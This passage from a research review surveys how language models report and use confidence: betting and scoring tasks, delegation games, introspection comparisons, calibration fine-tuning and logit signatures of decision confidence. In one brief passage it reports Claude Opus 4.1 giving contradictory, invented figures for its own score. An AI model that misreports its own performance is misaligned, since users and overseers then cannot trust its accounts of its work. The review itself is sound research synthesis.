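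The size of a shift also indicates how much worse a model treats one error than the other. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common and a wrong A is R times as bad as a wrong B, an ideal observer sets its criterion at −ln(R)/d′. On the source task, GPT-5's criterion of −1.21 fits a ratio of about 16, and DeepSeek's −0.43 fits a ratio of about 3. Neither ratio is wrong, because the prompts described the risk in ordinary language.

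### How both results can hold

The warning experiment tests whether a model's behaviour moves in the right direction, and a model can pass it by demanding more evidence for one answer. The expert experiment tests whether behaviour moves by the right amount, which requires the model to combine a stated accuracy with a stated cost and compare the result with its own confidence.

Another difference is that GPT-5 reasoned before answering, at the medium setting, whereas You and colleagues turned reasoning off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning. The models predicted, for example, whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a human. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. In some conditions it also specified that a wrong action cost four times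 as much as passing the case on. With those costs, a model should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often the model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could reason about them. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, but a 17-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Without stated costs, models differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they would act. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or pass the case on at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%.

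Even reasoning models can fail to weigh their confidence against the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models, several of them reasoning models, that they would lose λ points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a correct one and get 0 for declining. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100. A model that is 90% sure and answers at λ = 100 loses 9.1 points on average. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

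Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It did well when the prompt included its probability of being right, and badly when it had to rely on its own estimate. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a model can follow a rule about the stakes and still fail to use its own confidence when applying it.

Models also make mistakes in both directions. The models tested by You and colleagues asked for help that could only lose them points, while those tested by Wang and colleagues kept answering even when answering was ruinous. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often failed to call a tool that guaranteed the right answer, even when their confidence in their own answer was near zero. Models seem to favour a particular action in each set-up, largely regardless of the stakes.

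Newer models do better, at least when the probabilities are given. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, took 82.9% of the gambles worth more than the sure amount and 53.6% of those worth less, while GPT-5.2 took 99.2% and 2.6%. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), most older models had worked out the expected value correctly even when they chose something else, and newer ones act on it. Neither study tests whether models apply the same rule to their own uncertainty.

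### Odds, points and money

A bet combines confidence and stakes. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025; posted December 2024) asked three models for fair betting odds on their answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. The model had to accept a one-dollar bet on either side, which gave it a reason to quote the odds it believed. Odds of 3:1 in favour of an answer mean 75% confidence, and odds of 1:1 mean 50%, which is a guess on a yes-or-no question.

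GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 on 55% of its answers, and on 81% when a shorter prompt asked for fair odds. Yet it got 67% of the questions right, and when asked to think again about answers it had given even odds, it kept 96% of them. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that it misunderstood the odds, perhaps because they had told it to be brief. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral's model interpreted "odds" in other ways, and their odds bore no significant relation to accuracy. These models are two years old, but the study shows that a model's bets can reflect how well it understands betting more than how confident it is.

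Points are easier to understand, but they have the same problem as human wagers. In the *MIRROR* (2026) benchmark, a model answers and then bets 1 to 10 points, winning them if it is right and losing them if it is wrong. As in the human experiments, the best strategy is to bet the maximum whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that bets 6 when it is fairly sure may be using the bet as a confidence scale, or it may be averse to losses, as many people are.

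Models have a better reason to vary their stakes when their budget is limited. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted whether six other models had answered questions correctly, and bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. They made 150 predictions a round but started with a million coins, enough for only ten maximum bets, so they had reason to save large bets for the predictions they were surest of. They did this fairly well, with about 99% of the largest bets right, compared with about 74% of the small ones.

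When the odds differ between bets, a sensible stake can fall as confidence rises. Someone who gives an underdog a 30% chance expects to gain 50 cents per dollar staked if a win earns four dollars per dollar. If they give a favourite an 80% chance and a win earns only 20 cents per dollar, they expect to lose 4 cents per dollar. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents bet on the tournament at a bookmaker's odds. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. Claude staked more on unlikely results whose odds it considered too generous, which is sound in principle, but those bets tended to lose and it was the only agent to end with a net loss. Claude may still have used its confidence to set its stakes, but its losses suggest that its estimates were worse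 than the market's.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) separated the effect of betting from the effect of the stakes by posing the same decision in three ways. In one of their three settings, a model decides whether to test a patient for kidney disease. It reads either that it should test if the chance of disease is above 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test, or that testing is a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. In all three versions, a model that maximises its expected score should test when the chance of disease is above 20%.

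Weaker models switched at different points depending on the version, and often needed a stronger belief before they took the bet. This could be risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they show, the differences largely disappeared and the thresholds came closest to the instructed ones. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined. A bet therefore adds little to a plain rating from those models, though these ratings are probabilities of facts about the world, not ratings of an answer the model has already given.

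### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Researchers can also apply the decision rule to a model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. When Wang and colleagues did this, every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam improved. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, where declining every question scores 0, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. Gemini's score stayed negative because its average confidence was 89% even though most of its answers were wrong, and no decision rule can correct that.

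You et al. tried the same remedy on trivia questions with a real expert, the model Qwen3-32B. An external rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the eight models' own choices. But a cruder rule, which replaced each answer's confidence with the model's overall accuracy, did just as well. The benefit came from accounting for the price, and the models' confidence in particular answers added nothing. That confidence had limited room to help, because in 7 of the 18 conditions the price determines the best choice at any level of confidence.

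*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) turns this external rule into a measure of confidence, the Behavioral Alignment Score. It assumes users with different confidence thresholds, where a user with threshold t accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the same penalty into test instructions to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers.

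BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer, so the average is

s, if the answer is right

s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one −1.4. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6. If a model states confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Overstating confidence lowers the score much more than understating it. A model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.48 points if it says 80%, 0.42 if it says 60% and 0.07 if it says 99%.

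Wu and colleagues calculated BAS scores for twelve models on three sets of questions. Every score was positive on medical multiple-choice questions and negative on SimpleQA, where users who relied on the stated confidence would on average have done better to ignore the models. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same accuracy and expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) on SimpleQA, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral's model −1.26 because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score to −0.25. Recalibrating its ratings on a separate set of questions raised it to 0.02, but the model was still close to useless on SimpleQA because only about a fifth of its answers were right.

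BAS therefore measures how useful a system's confidence is, and it combines accuracy, calibration and sensitivity in one score. For example, the first of Cacioli's two imaginary systems, System A, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it scores 0.67. System B can tell them apart and scores 0.70, although it is less accurate and miscalibrated.

The score is also very sensitive to confidence near 100%. A wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity, so stated confidence has to be capped just below that. Such a mistake loses 3.6 points with a cap of 99% and 5.9 with a cap of 99.9%. For models that often write 100, as Dai and Wang found with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the choice of cap can affect the score as much as anything the model does.

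## Does confidence track the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

Surface cues alone can produce a high score. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, and a test has equal numbers of each. If it gives every geography answer the same high confidence and every chemistry answer the same low confidence, its type 2 AUROC is 0.81, about the same as the best model in Cacioli's atlas. Anyone who knew the model's past accuracy in each subject could have given the same ratings.

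Topic is one such cue. Rare names, exact dates and long calculations also make a question look hard. The text that models learn from contains a lot of evidence about which questions people get wrong, so a model could learn to express doubt where a person would. Smith's dolphin could have relied on a single cue, the pitch of the tone, but a question in words contains many cues, and nobody has a complete list of them.

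Some of these cues come from how researchers build their tests, as Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) explain in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A model can get about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the format alone helps predict success. If a dataset asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and accepts only "physics", it marks other correct answers wrong, and a predictor can learn that answers to such questions are often marked wrong. They also criticise SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?". That question has the same label for every model, whatever the model knows about mountains, so reading comprehension is enough to classify it.

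Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a predictor's success reflects the model's own state by subtracting the success of a predictor that uses only information about the question. This can understate self-knowledge. If a model has weak memories of chemistry, both the topic and the weak memories predict its errors, and subtracting this way counts all of that shared information as information about the topic.

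### Predicting success from the question alone

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early study that addressed this problem directly. The researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know", and added an extra output to the model to produce it. To set the training targets, they had each model answer each trivia question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 of the answers were right, the target was a 67% chance of success.

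The table shows how well the predictions of the largest model (52 billion parameters) separated questions it could usually answer from those it could not. In the last column, training covered every task except the maths word problems.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
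| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictor transferred to other tasks with uneven success, and its probabilities there were often badly calibrated. Because it transferred, it can't rely only on cues specific to trivia, but it could still be using general signs of difficulty. Those signs are probably clearest in arithmetic problems, where transfer was best.

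Kadavath and colleagues also tested how the model's confidence changed when they added information to the prompt. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%. Hints also raised predictions for maths problems, although misleading hints partly fooled the model. These changes are sensible, but a person who read the same prompt could also see that the article contained the answer.

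To separate self-knowledge from difficulty, the researchers compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters but different training text. They used only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 40.8% and B's was 47.7%. Each model was therefore more confident on the questions that it alone got right, by about six percentage points. If their confidence had depended only on general difficulty, both models would have been more confident on the same set.

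This small difference could come from the training, since each predictor had learned from its own model's results and might have learned which topics that model was good at. So the researchers trained both models on the same results. A and B were then equally good at predicting A's success (AUROC 0.863), while B was slightly better than A at predicting B's (0.872 against 0.846), so starting from the model being predicted helped in one of the two cases.

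*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar signal without retraining the model. The researchers trained linear probes on activity recorded after the question but before the answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did. These probes may also be tracking the difficulty of the question rather than the model's own knowledge, because a question about an obscure subject is hard for most models whichever dataset it comes from.

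### Passing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out tests that psychologists give to animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Before the game, the prompt lists 50 other questions and shows which of them the teammate got right. The prompt also includes the model's own earlier answers to these questions, but not whether they were correct.

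Suppose the model and its teammate each get half of the questions right. If the model passes its teammate exactly the questions it would have missed, the teammate gets half of those right and the team's accuracy rises to 75%. If the model passes questions at random, the team's accuracy stays at 50%. As in the animal tests, the model never has to state its confidence.

Ackerman tested 17 models that six developers released between February 2024 and August 2025, counting a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. The models played on multiple-choice and short-answer versions of two question sets, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions). Each model had also answered all the questions in an ordinary test, so Ackerman could estimate which ones it would get right.

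The main result is a partial correlation between whether the model got a question right in the ordinary test and whether it chose to answer that question in the game. A partial correlation measures how closely two things go together after removing what other factors can predict. Ackerman removed the effects of topic, type of answer, difficulty as rated by people, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

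Many models still answered more of the questions they knew, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in the choices. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

A model can be confident for good reason and still be wrong, so judging its decisions only by correctness is harsh. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the ordinary multiple-choice test. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one option. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to answer or delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The decisions reflected the models' uncertainty better than their correctness.

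The models also used surface cues, often badly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more of the questions they were better at. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Surface cues were often as predictive of delegation as correctness or entropy.

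Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone. One reason is that OpenAI's models nearly always chose to answer rather than delegate, and some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Another is that models gave a different answer than in the ordinary test on up to about 30% of the questions they kept. The explanations Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave for its choices were unreliable. It put its own score on the first 50 questions at 22% in one reply and 64% in another, though it had never seen a score.

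The game worked better than two simpler tests. When Ackerman asked models for plain confidence ratings, the ratings followed surface cues more closely than the game decisions did and usually followed entropy less closely. When models could pass on a question, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer, their choices also depended more on apparent difficulty than in the game. In a further version, models first chose between answering and delegating, and saw the question again only if they chose to answer. This kept possible answers from competing with the option to delegate, and the effect shrank but did not disappear.

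These controls remove only the cues that Ackerman measured. For example, an unfamiliar name in a short question about a popular topic might raise both the entropy and the tendency to delegate, and none of the measured cues would capture it. The game therefore provides good evidence that a model's decisions follow its own uncertainty, but weaker evidence that an outsider could not have predicted them from the questions.

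### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Hampton's test for private mechanisms compares a subject's predictions about itself with an outside observer's, so it does not require a list of cues. For a language model, the observer can be another model with the same information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) build this comparison into their definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A system introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a system without this advantage to a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else in the room could have read.

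They applied the definition to an earlier claim that models can report their own temperature setting. Four OpenAI and Google models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models almost always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Overall, they did no better than chance, and they judged the temperature behind their own sentences no more accurately than the temperature behind another model's.

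The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the response would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the result.

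In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not retrain it to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reads off the relevant feature. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user doubted their answer. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did about itself (76.5% against 74.5%).

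*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Mahowald and Hu, offers a different explanation. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, each will predict itself best because it is most similar to itself, even without special access to its own knowledge. A test of self-knowledge should therefore compare a model with a very similar one, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

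The researchers tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and then asked the model which sentence was better. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match those of a twin, a model that differs only in its random starting point. The correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher within a model than between twins. After the researchers adjusted for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, even when the text was a random string of words with no right continuation.

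Song, Mahowald and Hu disagree with Binder's group about what counts as a fair test. They point out that Binder's group trained its models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. They also accept that larger, closed models might have passed the test they used. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the findings by accepting that models predict themselves better than others do, and attributing this to learned concepts that a model can use and others can't. On this view, a model could predict itself better without any awareness of how it processes information.

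A reasonable reading of Binder's results seems to be that a model works out what it would say by processing the prompt. This gives it information that a dissimilar outsider lacks, even without a separate monitor. This information helps less with confidence, because the model must still judge whether its answer is right.

More recent studies are also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts, and found that each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their own past behaviour to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual rates, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28. By contrast,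 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped more in predicting its later behaviour than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. However, the other models all came from different families, so some of the advantage could be due to their being less similar to the model being predicted.

### Predicting correctness

Few of these experiments concern whether an answer is right, but Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison to that question in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the two were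 about equally good. Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions were right 78.2% of the time.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting that Llama will succeed would do as well as either model. A test where neither model beats a constant guess can hardly reveal an advantage for self-prediction. AUROC would be a better measure because a constant guess scores 0.5, the chance level.

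Xiao and colleagues also trained a small outside model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models. It judged the answers of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for Llama's own judgment of whether its answers were true. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.71. Unlike the models judging themselves, the outside model had learned from thousands of marked answers. These results show that a user may do better with an outside judge, but they don't settle whether a model has private information. To test that, researchers would have to check whether adding the model's own confidence improves the outside model's predictions.

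### Training a model to report its confidence

If a model has useful information about its own accuracy but reports it badly, training should help. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled a model's answers to each training question repeatedly and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then trained the model to give that answer and to state, as its confidence, the actual accuracy of answers that appeared about as often.

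On new questions from the same sources, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings became much more informative. The type 2 AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on school maths problems and from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains did not come from better answers. Without the conversion to actual accuracy, the AUROC was about the same but calibration was much worse, because the model was too consistent in its wrong answers.

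They also trained models on a second task, in which a model chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ordinary confidence ratings on three subjects that were not part of any training.

| Subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
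| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings helped with new subjects, though calibration got worse on the misconceptions. Training on comparisons did not improve ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons. If the model had learned to read a single internal signal of certainty, it should have been able to use it in both tasks. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but made Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

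The gains do not show whether the model's confidence draws on its own knowledge or on features of the question. The training targets depended on the model's own answers, but the model could have matched them by learning which kinds of question it answers consistently. Steyvers and colleagues did not train a second model on the same targets to test whether it could learn them equally well.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* goes further in controlling for cues. The researchers asked the model each question in two separate conversations, once for the answer and once for whether it knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and moved its parameters towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 0 for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 for anything else. The AUROC of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters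 rose from 0.60 to about 0.75. The model also became better at saying "I don't know" when a prompt allowed it, although the training had never used that format.

For the strictest control, the researchers taught an even smaller Qwen model facts about invented events, which it could not have seen before. This raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1.5% to 52%. At first, its reports of what it knew were barely informative, with a type 2 d′ of 0.20. After training on ordinary trivia, this rose to 0.65, even though the model had never practised reporting its knowledge of the invented events.

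Barrett and colleagues showed that type 2 d′ depends on how readily a model answers "yes", so the exact size of this gain is uncertain. The model was also trained on only half of the question-and-answer pairs, so it may have recognised those questions without checking whether it could recall the answers. Even so, an outsider who did not know which pairs were in the training data could not have used that cue.

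### Tests that tell the two apart

Each of the following tests excludes a different way in which confidence could follow difficulty.

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Control for features of the question | Topic, length, rated difficulty and other measured cues | Cues that nobody measured |
| Compare with an outside predictor | Cues that the outsider can learn from questions and past results | An outsider that is too weak or too unlike the model |
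| Use questions on which two models differ | Difficulty that is the same for both models | Knowledge of which topics each model is good at |
| Measure confidence before and after the model learns one fact | Everything in the wording of the question, which stays the same | A general rise in confidence after training, or recognition of the question |
| Require a new kind of response | Learned habits of stating confidence or refusing | Surface cues that also guide the new response |

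The outside predictors should include a model very similar to the one being tested, as Song, Mahowald and Hu recommend. Questions on which two models differ should come from the same topic, so that a model can't succeed by knowing which subjects it is strong in. In perception tasks, experimenters can hold difficulty fixed by adjusting the stimulus, which is hard to do with trivia questions.

The test with one new fact needs several comparisons. Teaching the model an unrelated fact shows whether training raises confidence in general. Teaching it a false answer shows whether confidence depends on the answer being true or only on how strongly the model remembers it. A model that becomes sure of a false answer may still be monitoring its memory well, because nothing inside it marks the answer as false.

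A single experiment could combine most of these controls. Researchers could randomly split a set of invented facts in half and teach each half to a different copy of the same model. Both copies would then see the same questions and choose whether to answer or delegate each one. If each copy answered the questions from its own half and delegated the rest, neither general difficulty nor topic could explain the pattern. An outsider who didn't know which copy had learned which facts would do no better than chance at predicting which copy could answer a question. To separate knowing an answer from recognising a question, the researchers could also show each copy some questions without their answers during training. A copy that monitored its knowledge would delegate those, however familiar they looked.

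## What does the confidence signal inside a model represent?

The probabilities that a language model assigns to its answers help predict which answers are right, but we can't infer from this what the probabilities measure. They could reflect the strength of the model's evidence, or a looser preference that happens to correlate with accuracy but is partly due to irrelevant things, such as a habit of choosing option A. Researchers who study decisions in animals and people have a theory of how confidence should behave if it comes from the evidence, and they have begun to test language models against it.

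### Why errors on easy trials should have low confidence

In the theory of statistical decision confidence, confidence is the probability of being correct, computed from the same noisy evidence that produced the choice. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, derived what follows from this definition. Suppose an observer again judges whether dots drift left or right, and the motion has a strength that is positive for right and negative for left. The observer has only a noisy impression of it:

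impression = strength + noise.

As in Fleming and Daw's first-order model, the sign of the impression gives the choice and its distance from zero gives the confidence. If all strengths are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, confidence is

Φ(|x| / σ),

where x is the impression, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a value. With σ at 1, an impression 0.5 from zero gives 69% confidence and an impression 2 from zero gives 98%.

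Suppose the dots drift to the right with a strength of 2. The observer answers "left" only if the noise is below −2. Noise far below −2 is much rarer than noise just below it, so most wrong impressions fall just left of zero. Wrong impressions fall farther from zero when the motion is weaker, with an average distance of 0.80 at strength 0 and only 0.37 at strength 2. The observer is therefore less confident in its errors when the stimulus is stronger, as the table shows.

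| Strength | Correct answers | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 64% |

Researchers call these two diverging lines the folded X-pattern. It is the pattern that Lak and colleagues found in the waiting times of rats.

In the first row, the observer is on average 75% confident in answers that are right half the time, because it can't tell that the motion was absent, and impressions as strong as the ones it gets usually come from real motion. Hangya and colleagues prove that this average is exactly 75% for any symmetrical noise, as long as all strengths are equally common. If we instead group trials by confidence, the observer's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. So even a perfect observer looks overconfident on the hardest trials and underconfident on easy ones, and a researcher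 who sorts a model's answers by difficulty should expect some of the same pattern.

Confidence should also predict accuracy among trials of the same strength. At strength 1, the observer is right 84% of the time overall, 96% of the time when its impression is more than 1 away from zero, and 72% of the time otherwise.

The folded X-pattern depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is. If an experimenter presents all trials of one strength together, the observer can learn their difficulty and adjust its confidence. Its confidence would then fall to 50% at strength 0, so its confidence in errors could not fall further as strength increased.

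### Testing the difference between two logits

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model's preference between two answers behaves like the observer's impression. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. For two answers, A and B, the logit of A minus the logit of B is the natural logarithm of the odds of A over B. The sign of this difference shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly. For example, a difference of 2 means that A has a probability of 88% when only A and B are considered.

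Kumaran and colleagues looked for four signatures. As the stimulus favours A more strongly, the model should choose A more often, and the logit difference should rise. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with a larger difference should be right more often. The size of the difference should also show the folded X-pattern. Almost any sensible preference score would pass the first two tests, so the evidence comes mainly from the last two, which are the only ones that also appear in Hangya and colleagues' list of four signatures. Kumaran's list leaves out the 75% prediction, which applies to a probability, not a raw logit difference.

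The last two signatures need trials that have the same strength but different internal evidence. In people, this variation arises because the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time. But a language model run without random sampling always computes the same logits for the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues made many images of each strength that differed in irrelevant details.

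The researchers used three perceptual tasks. In the contrast task, the model judged which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, with new random patches on every trial. In the size task, it compared two circles that were shifted by up to 6 pixels. In the shape task, it called a rounded rectangle angular or round, and the rectangle's size varied by up to 6%. No true boundary separates angular from round shapes, so the researchers used the point at which each model switched from one word to the other. An "error" in this task is an answer that conflicts with the model's own usual boundary.

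In Kumaran's experiment, all of this variation is in the images, where an outside observer could in principle find it too. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys, by contrast, were affected by noise in their senses even when the dots were identical. Kumaran's experiment can show that the logit difference follows the evidence in a particular image, but not that the model has privileged access to anything.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed all four signatures in all three tasks. In the contrast task, stimulus strength separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.864. The logit difference alone scored 0.907, and the two together scored 0.926. Kumaran and colleagues grouped the trials into four bands by stimulus strength. Within a band, each extra unit of logit difference multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 60 for contrast, 7 for shape and 4 for size. Strength still varies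 a little within each band, which could explain part of the effect.

The slopes for right and wrong answers had opposite signs. In the contrast task, the size of the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of contrast gap between the patches on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. Widening the gap by 0.2 therefore increased the size of the logit difference by about 1.6 on correct trials and reduced it by about 0.2 on errors. The table gives slopes for this and other combinations of model and task, but each row has its own units, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

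| Model | Task | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | City populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | +48.7 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | City populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Shape | +150.9 | −34.6 |
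| Gemini 3 Flash | Contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |

Gemma 3's flat line for contrast errors is the only exception in the perceptual and memory tasks. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size judgments because its accuracy was 51%, barely above chance. Gemini 3 Flash reasons before it answers, and by the end of its reasoning the logits strongly favour one answer. The researchers therefore cut off the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer, which did not significantly change the model's accuracy.

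### From pictures to memory

The fourth task was to say which of two cities has the larger population. It follows *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016), which compared people's confidence with the theory in both perceptual and knowledge tasks. Here the strength is the ratio of the two populations, but the model has to recall them, so the ratio only roughly measures the evidence the model has.

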